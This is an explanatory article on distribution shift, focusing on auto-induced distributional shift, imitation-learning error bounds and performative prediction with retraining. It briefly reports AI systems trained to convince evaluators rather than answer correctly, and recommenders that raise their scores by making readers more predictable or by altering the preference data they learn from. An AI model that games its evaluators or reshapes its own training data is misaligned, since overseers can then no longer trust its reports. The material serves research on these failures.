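# Auto-induced distributional shift and the limits of fixing an AI system's environment

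## Mismatch failures and the remedies that change the environment

Distribution shift is a difference between the data or situations a machine-learning system learned from and those it encounters later. It is a common reason that systems do well in testing but badly in the world. Much of it has outside causes, such as a change of season, rising prices or a supplier's switch to a different camera. Some of it is caused by the system itself, when its outputs or actions change the conditions it then faces. Researchers call this auto-induced distributional shift. Many of the usual engineering responses to shift change the conditions in which the system learns or works and leave its objective alone. It is less clear whether those responses still work when the system is causing the shift.

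### Distribution shift

During training, an algorithm adjusts a system's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the system scores well on a set of examples or tasks. During deployment, people use the system on new cases. Developers have often assumed that the data in deployment will come from the same probability distribution as the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the closed-world assumption. The review covers self-driving vehicles, medical robots and similar machines, many of which work in places too varied for the assumption to hold.

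If x is the input to a system and y is the correct output, the probability of a given pair is the product of two factors, P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x), and either factor can change. P(x) is how often the input occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely y is to be the correct output for that input.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but the images have quite different brightness and contrast.

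In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the correct answer for the same input changes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a traffic-signal controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. If traffic patterns change, the same counts can be followed by very different traffic at the junction over the next few minutes.

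Concept shift, also known as concept drift, is perhaps harder to adapt to than covariate shift, according to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), because it changes P(y|x), which is what a supervised model tries to estimate. Some of the old examples become false under concept shift, whereas under covariate shift they are still true but include too few of the kind the model now needs.

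More can change when a system acts as well as predicts. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by taking actions and receiving a numerical reward. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five places where a shift can begin: the system's starting situation, what it can observe, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the world responds, and how the reward works. They compared learning methods under several of these changes and found that none did best under all of them. A claim that a system is "robust to distribution shift" therefore means little unless it specifies which shift.

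### Mismatch, malfunction and wrong goals

Mismatch, a term from evolutionary biology, is a kind of failure that a change in conditions can produce. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a trait T that evolved in an environment E1 and does harm in a different environment E2 that it did not do in E1.

The standard example is the human taste for sugar and fat. In *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) express the taste for sugar as an if-then rule: if there is sweet food, eat it at once. The rule served people well when food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit. Now that people are surrounded by cheap manufactured foods, the results of following it include heart disease and tooth decay. Cosmides and Tooby (1999) point out in *Toward an Evolutionary Taxonomy of Treatable Conditions* that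 sweetness no longer signals nutritional value. The case closely resembles concept shift, because the cue is the same but the consequences of acting on it have changed.

The example simplifies the science. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* argues that scarcity in the ancestral environment is not enough to explain unhealthy eating. Biologists and philosophers also disagree about how to define "mismatch". Lloyd and colleagues reserve the word for harmful cases, whereas Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, applies it whenever a changed environment stops a trait from producing the effects that natural selection favoured. By Cofnas's definition, a mouse with no cats to escape from is mismatched even though it is better off. The harmful sense is the useful one for studying AI failures. In that sense, a mismatch is a failure in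 which a trait or behaviour that suited past conditions does badly in present ones, though nothing in it is broken.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, deliberately produced failures of this kind in software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They took tasks that an agent had already solved, identified what the solution assumed about the machine, and made one of those assumptions false. For instance, an agent that saved its results to a normally writable folder might find that the folder is now read-only. The instruction and the grading program stayed the same, and the task could still be done.

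Average success across seven models fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on altered versions. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the seven on the original tasks, fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. The altered versions include only changes that defeated a known solution, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary software update would make an agent fail. They do show that being better at a task doesn't always mean coping better when its conditions change. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but almost thirteen points worse on the altered ones.

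Noticing the change was often easier than adapting to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised it in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of them and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

Cosmides and Tooby call a mechanism dysfunctional when an impairment stops it from doing the job it evolved to do. By that standard, the appetite for sweets is not dysfunctional. Whether a problem is a mismatch or a malfunction affects where to look for its cause. A doctor who treats a working mechanism as broken can make things worse. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of fever, which physicians once took for a disorder of temperature regulation and now recognise as a defence against infection.

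In engineered systems, malfunction and mismatch can occur together. Hodge and colleagues count sensor faults among the causes of covariate shift, since a camera that malfunctions and starts to produce blurred images gives an intact vision model inputs unlike those it learned from.

A mismatched system also differs from one that pursues the wrong goal well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways a system can end up with a wrong goal. In goal misspecification, developers or users supply a goal that imperfectly represents what they want. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns the wrong lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when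 they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) observes that goal misgeneralisation differs from other failures to generalise in that the model stays competent. The coin agent navigated easily to a place where nobody wanted it to go, whereas the software agent had the right goal but was blocked by the read-only folder.

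Mismatch failures are not always easy to distinguish from goal misgeneralisation, because a misgeneralised goal also stays hidden until conditions change. Restoring the old conditions can help tell them apart. Making the folder writable again solves the software agent's problem. Putting the coin back restores the other agent's score, but that agent is still heading for the spot rather than the coin, and the next change will expose the problem again. A misspecified goal causes harm under both the old and new conditions. The taste for sugar is harder to classify, since it could also be described as the competent pursuit of sweetness, a proxy for nourishment.

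### Two classes of remedy

Singh and colleagues represent a task as a triple (I, E, G), where I is the instruction, E the environment and G the grader. I and G determine what the agent has to accomplish, and E determines the conditions it works under. Some remedies change the instruction or the grader, and others change the environment.

An environment-side remedy changes the conditions in which a system learns or works without changing its objective. For example, if a vision model fails at night, developers can add night-time images to its training set. An objective-side remedy changes what developers train or instruct the system to pursue. For example, if a model has learned to persuade its evaluators, developers can reward it for answers that pass an independent check.

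Environment-side remedies come in four main kinds:

- Developers can restrict use to familiar conditions, as the makers of autonomous vehicles do when they specify an operational design domain, the range of conditions for which they claim that the system is safe.
- They can hold the surroundings fixed, or reset them, so that the old behaviour goes on fitting.
- They can widen the training conditions, so that fewer situations are new to the system when it meets them.
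- They can retrain the system on newer data with the same objective, often after monitoring has picked up a shift.

Biology has clear cases of fixing a mismatch by changing the environment. Birds on remote islands often evolve without any fear of mammals, then die in large numbers when people bring predators ashore. Conservationists can remove the predators. A smaller change is sometimes enough, as Lloyd and colleagues show with aquatic insects that lay their eggs on solar panels because the panels polarise light as water does. Adding white borders made the panels between 10 and 26 times less attractive to the insects without changing the insects themselves.

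Singh and colleagues tried widening the training conditions. They trained one copy of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 software tasks and a second copy on the same number of tasks, half of them in altered environments. Success on new altered tasks rose from 11.1% to 27.6%, while success on ordinary tasks barely changed (56.9% against 56.2%). That is a large gain from changing only the training environments, but the second copy still failed on most of the altered tasks.

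Retraining belongs among these remedies, even though it changes the system, because we classify remedies by what the designer alters directly. A retrained model does resemble the more fearful birds that Lloyd and colleagues mention breeding as another way to save the fearless ones. But training picks the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss ℓ(z; θ), a measure of error, over examples z from some distribution D, and retraining replaces D and keeps ℓ. The designer gets new parameters by running the old procedure on a more recent sample of the world, without revising what the system is for.

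Some remedies are mixed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that learns to go to the corner does nearly as well as one that learns to go to the cheese.

Standard training optimizes average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is not in the corner in a fraction α of the mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner scores at most α below the best possible average. If training stops once the mouse is within ε of that best average, it can end with a corner-seeking mouse when α ≤ ε.

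The alternative is to train against an adversary that picks the mazes where the mouse's regret is greatest. Regret is the gap between the reward the mouse can expect and the most that any mouse could expect in that maze. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise its regret by moving the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a mouse whose greatest regret is within ε of the lowest possible stays within ε of the best possible score under any later mix of the same mazes. Existing training methods minimise the greatest regret only approximately. In experiments, they resisted goal misgeneralisation better than standard training but sometimes still produced it.

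The reward for finding cheese stays the same throughout, as in an environment-side remedy, but the training criterion moves from the average case to the worst case, which changes what training selects for. The proof covers only the mazes in the set that the designers specified beforehand.

Remedies that change only the environment also depend on the designer, who sets the limits of permitted use, clears the surroundings, writes the training tasks or gathers the new data. Yet even in a simulated world whose rules never change, as Wibowo and colleagues note, a system that updates its way of choosing actions will visit different situations and so collect different data. Living things alter the conditions they meet even further when they dig, build and migrate, which biologists study as niche construction. The four remedies treat the environment as set by the designer, which leaves open what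 happens if the system changes it.

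## Shift caused by the system's own actions

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) coined the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for changes that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. External shift, by contrast, would have happened without the algorithm. For example, a crash predictor trained on summer data faces external shift when winter brings snowy roads. If drivers used the predictor to choose their routes and crowded onto the roads it rated safest, the change in traffic would be auto-induced.

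Auto-induced shift is defined by its cause, so it can be either covariate shift or concept shift. A news recommender that favours inflammatory articles might attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, which would change P(x), the mix of users. People tend to rate a false story as more accurate once they have seen it, so recommending such stories could change P(y|x), what a given user goes on to click.

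Other researchers draw much the same distinction using the terms endogenous and exogenous shift, or performative and intrinsic drift. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) uses ADS more narrowly, for cases where a system alters the data distribution "in pursuit of reward". That excludes many cases, such as a hospital risk model that pursues no reward after training but can still change which patients fall ill. Whoever retrains the model gets the altered data whether or not it was pursuing reward. Krueger and colleagues ran experiments on a separate question, whether a system learns to cause shift because doing so raises its score.

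*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that self-caused shift rarely occurs without shift from other causes. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) separates the causes in a simple linear environment. At each step the environment moves by Au + Bη, where u is the learner's action and η stands for influences that evolve independently of it. The drift is entirely external if A = 0 and entirely caused by the learner if B = 0. An observer who sees only the total movement can't tell how much came from each.

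Standard drift detectors can show that the data have changed but not why, according to Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*. They propose experimenting on the incoming cases instead. Their method divides the range of an input into bands, gives every case in a band the same prediction regardless of what the model would have predicted, and swaps the predictions at intervals. It then checks whether some cases become more or less common in response. In simulations without any self-caused shift, the method raised a false alarm up to 20% of the time. It also requires giving some real cases arbitrary predictions, which a hospital, for example, could hardly allow.

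### Boundary cases

Auto-induced shift can be good, bad or the whole purpose of a system. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an alert that warns drivers of an imminent collision. When the alert works, the driver brakes and avoids the crash, which makes the prediction false. The alert's data also shift in the way its designers wanted, since situations that used to end in a crash now mostly end in a near miss.

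Krueger and colleagues separate desirable from undesirable shift by whether the change fits the goal. A drop in crashes is desirable because the alert is meant to prevent them. The shift is undesirable when a recommender scores better because its readers have become more predictable, since the system has changed its task rather than done it well. In reinforcement learning, designers usually want the system to move the world into higher-reward states, so they want some self-caused shift.

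Medical risk scores can change the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes hospital models that predict which patients will soon be readmitted. A high score prompts preventive care, and if the care works, the patient stays at home. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that the model's predictions may then become less accurate, because it learned from patients who did not get this care. Scotland has met this problem while replacing a national score for emergency admissions. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, family doctors can already see the old scores and may act on them, which makes it harder to introduce a new version.

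Falling accuracy is therefore a poor sign of failure, and high accuracy can hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A clinic wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it uses a model to pick the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. Patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy, lose the treatment and die sooner, so the model separates the two groups even better than before. The paper also proves, for a simplified setting, that if a model's predicted probabilities match the observed rates both before and after deployment, using it has changed nothing.

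A well-known case from the 1990s is harder to classify. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk than the general population.

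The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Patients' own behavior may also have reduced deaths. People with asthma probably notice breathing trouble earlier and seek care sooner, according to the abstract of *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

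Doctors and patients had produced this pattern before any model existed, so it was not auto-induced shift. Nothing had shifted yet either, and the predictions of low risk would have stayed accurate as long as asthmatic patients kept getting the same care. Krueger and colleagues treat the case as an example of harmful ADS only if hospitals then gave asthmatic patients less aggressive treatment because of the predictions. More of those patients would have died, and the link between asthma and survival would have reversed. Retraining on the new records might eventually have corrected the rule, but only after those deaths had occurred.

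The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the team judged them too risky to use on patients. It knew how to fix the asthma problem, but not what similar patterns the networks had learned. The team chose logistic regression, a simpler method that had learned the same rule but let people find the weight on asthma and change it. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 patients and found the asthma pattern again. They suspected the same explanation for the low risk that the model gave to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain.

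In several of these cases somebody else makes the change, such as the driver who brakes or the doctor who calls the patient in. The change still counts as self-caused, because these people were responding to the system and would have acted differently without it. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) studies an example from control engineering, in which a machine moves among other agents and keeps a safety margin in case it mispredicts where they will go. Engineers set the margin using data on how the other agents moved around an earlier version of the controller. The new margin changes how the machine moves, and the other agents react to that, so the data no longer describe them.

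A system can cause a shift without being to blame for it. The definition sets no limit on how long the causal chain can be. Suppose a city rebuilds a junction partly because of delays that a traffic controller caused, and drivers then change their habits. The controller only partly caused this later shift, and it may be impossible to work out how much it contributed.

A system can also cause shift by moving to a new environment without changing that environment. Suppose a robot that learned to drive inside a warehouse takes a short cut through the yard, where it is raining. This counts as ADS because Krueger and colleagues define ADS by the distribution of the algorithm's own inputs, and the robot's choice of route changed those inputs. If a worker had carried the robot outside, the shift would have been external.

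### Three routes back to the system

A system's behaviour can affect its later inputs through other people and institutions, objects it leaves in its workspace, and the record of its own outputs.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes how people and other algorithms adapt once a system is in use. Students may reorganise their studying around an AI tutor, so the tutor is then used by a different kind of learner. When employers start to screen job applications by algorithm, applicants may rewrite their CVs and recruiters may change their criteria. Pricing programs can likewise learn from each other's prices. Developers can update a model within days, but new skills, laws and customs take weeks, months or years to develop, so a short trial could easily end before most of the shift occurs.

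A system can also change its own later inputs by altering its workspace, even if nobody responds to its actions. A robot that drops a box in an aisle has to steer around it on the next trip. Similarly, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that a software agent's incorrect output can become an incorrect command that influences later steps.

A system's actions can change its record, which is whatever it or its successor later reads or learns from. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of a company that uses a system to target promotions at customers it wants to keep. The system's decisions determine which cases later models observe and train on. Similarly, a lender that uses a model to approve loans learns only whether approved applicants repay. Rejected applicants drop out of the data, though they may be no different from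 before. Syed and colleagues note that software agents' memory can carry corrupted information from one session to the next.

Routes can combine, as in an example from *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A model gives a patient with lung failure and a previous stem cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital withholds ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, from anyone with a predicted chance below 10%, and the patient dies. Because of the hospital's rule, the prediction led to the death, which then enters the retraining data as evidence that such patients rarely survive. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar danger for language models that learn from people's preferences. If a model has altered the preference data, each new round of training on that data can deepen the shift.

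Blocking one way a system's actions change its later inputs may not block the others. Restoring a folder to its original contents removes the files an agent left there, but it doesn't make job applicants forget what they have learned about a screening program.

### New states and new responses

A system can cause distributional shift just by moving into unfamiliar parts of an unchanged environment. For example, a chess program that starts to favour a rare opening will meet rare positions, though the rules of chess stay the same. Wibowo and colleagues treat this as a problem of data coverage rather than a shift in the environment: the training data include too few of the states that the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) now leads to.

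In other cases the world starts to respond differently to the same action. Let P(s'|s, a) be the probability that the world moves to state s' after the system takes action a in state s. In the chess example, P is fixed. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies environments in which both P and the reward function depend on the deployed policy π, written P_π and r_π. One of its examples is a self-driving car that changes how pedestrians and other drivers behave. If pedestrians learn that the car always stops, they may step out in front of it more often, so driving down the same street at the same speed leads to a different result. The combined response of everyone else has changed, although the laws of physics, as Trivedi and colleagues note of such cases, have not.

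If a system reaches new states but the world still responds to its actions as before, the old data remain accurate, and a developer can fill the gaps with data from the new states. Once the world's responses change, some of the old data become inaccurate, and adding new data to them may not help.

Whether the car has changed the world's rules or only its state depends partly on what the designer counts as the state. If the state included each pedestrian's beliefs about the car, the world could be following fixed rules, and the car would only have reached a state in which pedestrians expect it to stop. But developers usually can't observe those beliefs, so in their data the rules appear to have changed.

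### Compounding error in imitation learning

Some of the oldest exact results on self-caused shift concern a learner that reaches new states in an unchanged world. In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings of the expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the learned policy influences which states it later has to act in. If the learner drifts towards the kerb, it sees a view of the road that is missing from the recordings because the expert never drifted, and it is then more likely to make another mistake.

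Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. On the states that the expert visits, the learner picks the wrong action at an average rate of ε per step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the resulting bound as

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε,

where J(π) is the learner's expected total cost and J(π\*) is the expert's. A simple argument shows where the square comes from. Adding up the error rates over T steps, the chance that the learner ever departs from the expert's path is at most Tε. After a departure the recordings are no guide to what the learner will do, so in the worst case it pays the full cost of all T steps. T times Tε is T²ε.

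With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the chance of a departure is at most 0.1 and the expected extra cost is at most 10. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the extra cost would be Tε, or 0.1.

The learner can lose that much. Suppose that all its errors fall on the first step, where it goes wrong one time in ten, and that a run that starts with an error never recovers. Its error rate averaged over the 100 steps is 0.001, and its expected loss is 10.

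Ross and colleagues also give a milder example, in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training it sees the correct previous item, but later it has to rely on its own output, much as a language model does when it writes. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2,

which is about 4.7 for the same T and ε. That is less than half the worst case but still 47 times Tε.

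Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's runs. It then acts on its own, and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Over several rounds, the training set grows to include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

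A policy with error rate ε on the states it reaches itself has an extra cost of at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When u = 1, the bound in the example is 0.1. If a car drifts towards the kerb, u may be small, because a good driver can steer back. But no driver can recover a car that has gone off a cliff, so u can then be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 10.

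An error rate of 0.001 may also be harder to reach on the learner's own states than on the expert's. DAgger is guaranteed only to produce, given enough rounds, a policy that comes close to the lowest error rate any single policy could have across all the states visited. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

DAgger is an environment-side remedy because it changes only the training data and keeps the objective of copying the expert. It works against self-caused shift because the learner's behaviour determines which data the developers collect. It also requires that an expert can label the states the learner reaches and could recover from the learner's mistakes.

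Later work found that plain copying often does better than the T²ε bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied learners trained with logarithmic loss, which is larger the less probability the learner gave to the expert's action. They too use the fact that the learner's total shortfall relative to the expert is at most T times the chance that it ever departs from the expert's path. But they bound that chance directly, without adding up an error rate over the steps. With n recorded runs and |Π| candidate policies, the bound on that chance is of the order of log|Π|/n, which doesn't depend on T. For a given number of runs and candidates, the limit on the shortfall therefore grows in proportion to T.

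The proof relies on the fact that the learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. The expert's recordings are therefore enough to estimate how often the learner will leave the path, even though they don't show what happens afterwards. The older bound still holds when only the learner's average error rate is known. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards rescaled to make tasks of different lengths comparable, the learner's shortfall did not grow as the tasks got longer.

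The result requires that the expert always act the same way in the same state, that the candidates include the expert's policy, and that the learner use the same parameters at every step, as most learners do in practice. If each step has its own parameters, the quadratic growth returns, though DAgger can remove it when mistakes are recoverable. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the number of recorded runs needed for a given accuracy can grow as T² in the worst case, even for a learner that can consult the expert as it learns.

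## Performative prediction and when retraining catches up

When people respond to a model, each new version that developers deploy changes the data, and developers usually cope by retraining on the latest data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining reaches a stable model. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The word comes from the philosophy of language. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of "I promise", which performs an action rather than describing one.

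A bank's credit model can be performative in two ways. If the model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely and so changes P(y|x). Applicants may also learn which features the model uses and alter them, which changes P(x).

### The framework

As before, θ stands for a model's parameters and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a case z = (x, y). Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution of ordinary supervised learning with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss on that distribution:

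PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters affect this quantity twice, through the predictions and through the data. A developer usually doesn't know D and so can't minimise PR directly. What the developer can do is deploy a model, collect the cases that follow, find the model that fits them best and deploy that one. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

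A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data it brings about, so that retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Neither property implies the other. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is easier to check. Checking it takes one round of retraining, whereas checking optimality requires comparing the model with every alternative, each on the data that alternative would bring about.

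### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The actual chance of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μX is a bias that doesn't depend on the forecast and εθX is the forecast's effect. The model's loss is the squared error.

Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. If forecasts had no effect, the best parameter would be μ, or 0.2. Once a model with parameter θₜ is in use, the coin's actual bias is μ + εθₜ, so retraining gives

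θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ.

Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.22, 0.222 and then 0.2222. Each round removes nine tenths of the remaining distance to the stable point, μ/(1 − ε), which is about 0.222.

The performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. The table compares the three models when X = +1.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | Actual rate of heads | Performative risk |
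|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best if forecasts had no effect | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| Performatively stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The stable model's forecasts match what happens. The optimal model's forecasts overstate the coin's bias, but this lowers its loss because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Retraining would remove the exaggeration, since the best fit to the data the optimal model produces is 0.225. Whether a learning algorithm would find this strategy on its own is a separate question.

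### When retraining settles

Whether retraining converges depends on how strongly the data respond to the model and on the shape of the loss. The sensitivity ε bounds that response, so if the parameters of two models differ by one unit, the resulting distributions differ by at most ε. Perdomo and colleagues measure this difference by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

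The convergence result also requires the loss to be γ-strongly convex and β-jointly smooth. Strong convexity means the loss curves upwards in θ at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ, so it has a single lowest point. Joint smoothness means the loss's slope in θ changes by at most β when either θ or z moves by one unit. If ε < γ/β, repeated risk minimization converges to a unique stable model from any starting point.

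To see why, suppose that two deployed models differ by one unit. Their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their average loss curves differ by at most εβ. Because each curve's slope changes at a rate of at least γ, the lowest points of the two curves, which are the retrained models, are at most εβ/γ apart. When that ratio is below 1, each round of retraining brings the models closer together. At a ratio of 0.5, the distance to the stable model at least halves each round, and after ten rounds it is less than a thousandth of its starting value.

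Without these conditions, retraining can fail. Suppose the outcome is always 1 + εθ, where θ is the forecast, and the loss is again squared error. The ratio εβ/γ then equals ε. At ε = 1 the forecast rises by one each round, and above 1 it moves away from the stable point exponentially unless it starts there. If the loss has no curvature, retraining may swing between two extremes however small ε is.

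A sudden jump in the response can also prevent convergence. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, θ is a forecast between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 1 produces the outcome 0, so retraining changes the forecast to 0. That produces the outcome 1, so retraining changes the forecast back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable model exists, and each forecast in the cycle has the maximum loss of 1. The optimal forecast is 1/2, which has a loss of 0.25. A navigation app could behave similarly if it sent all its users to whichever road had been clear the day before.

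Farina and Perdomo (2026) write in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common in practice because institutions often act on cutoffs. If a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, a tiny change in the model can move a student across it and considerably change that student's prospects.

### How far a stable model can be from the best one

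Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2L_zε/γ apart, where L_z is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Let d be the distance between them. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher by at least γd²/2, because the loss is strongly convex. Deploying the optimal model changes the data, which can lower its loss by at most L_zεd. That reduction must make up the difference, so γd²/2 can't exceed L_zεd, and dividing both sides by γd/2 gives the bound.

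When ε is small, a developer who retrains until the model stops changing also ends up close to the optimum, but when ε is larger, the bound can be too loose to help, even if the condition for convergence still holds. A variant of the coin example shows how bad the result can be. Let μ = 0 and ε = 0.6, so that only the forecast affects the coin, and let θ range from −0.5 to 0.5. The ratio γ/β is 1, so retraining must converge.

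Suppose the first model has θ = 0.5 and forecasts heads with certainty when X = +1. Heads then comes up 80% of the time, and the performative risk is 0.2. Retraining lowers the forecast to 80% to match, but the weaker forecast has less effect on the coin, which now comes up heads 68% of the time. Further retraining lowers the forecast until it reaches 50% and the coin is fair. That model is stable and its forecasts are accurate on average, but its risk of 0.25 is the highest of any model in the range. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier proofs that stable models can be the worst available.

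### A simulated bank

To test convergence, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that kept retraining its credit model. They used 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset, with ten features each. About 45% of the records belonged to people who had defaulted. In the simulation, people could change three features in response to the model: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they held.

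In each round, the bank fitted a logistic regression to predict default. Applicants then shifted each of three features from its original value by ε times the feature's weight in the model, in the direction that lowered their predicted risk. A larger ε meant that features were easier to change. These changes did not affect who defaulted, so the applicants were only gaming the model. The bank then retrained on the altered records to start the next round.

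The model stopped changing after a few rounds when ε was small but never settled when ε was large. In a smaller version with two features, both open to manipulation, the stable model was close to the optimal one when ε was small, and the retrained models oscillated when ε was large.

The theorem's condition was stricter than necessary. Of the values of ε tested, only 0.01 met it. Perdomo and colleagues also tried a variant in which the bank took a single step of gradient descent per round instead of refitting the model completely. None of those runs met the corresponding condition, but the ones with small ε converged.

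The simulation is better evidence about retraining than about borrowers, since real applicants do not follow a formula. The simulated bank also learned whether each applicant defaulted, which a real lender can't learn about applicants it rejects. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted applicants can misdirect the procedure and undermine the guarantee of convergence.

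### Strong influence and stable signals

On a large platform, the model's influence may be far from small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives the videos with high predictions more prominence. Suppose that average watch time is aq + bf, where q is the video's quality, f is the platform's prediction, and a and b are the weights of the two. Retraining then gives

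fₜ₊₁ = (aq + bfₜ)/(1 + δ),

where δ is the size of a penalty on large predictions, which the platform can set to zero.

If quality has a weight of 0.1 and the prediction a weight of 0.9, retraining without a penalty still converges to q. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 rounds to remove 90% of it. Retraining converges because quality affects the data in every round, while the influence of the first prediction fades.

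If b is 2, predictions without a penalty grow without limit. With a penalty of δ = 4, they settle at aq/3. The videos are then in the right order, but actual watch time is five times the prediction. Hardt concludes that the ranking stays correct under strong feedback, but the predicted values do not. The ranking can also be wrong if prominence increases watch time more for some videos than for others. Suppose that quality contributes 0.1 to the watch time of one video and 0.2 to that of a better one, but b is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 1 and 0.4, so the worse video ranks higher.

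Unlike plain retraining, the penalty is partly an objective-side remedy, because it changes what the platform trains the model to minimise.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from their predecessors. If real text makes up a tenth of the data in each round and the latest model writes the rest, the gap between the model and the real text shrinks by a tenth per round. Developers often keep the old data and add to it. If each addition has the same proportions, the gap shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, so t must grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap. Both results assume that every model fits its training data perfectly.

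### Environments with memory and mixtures of models

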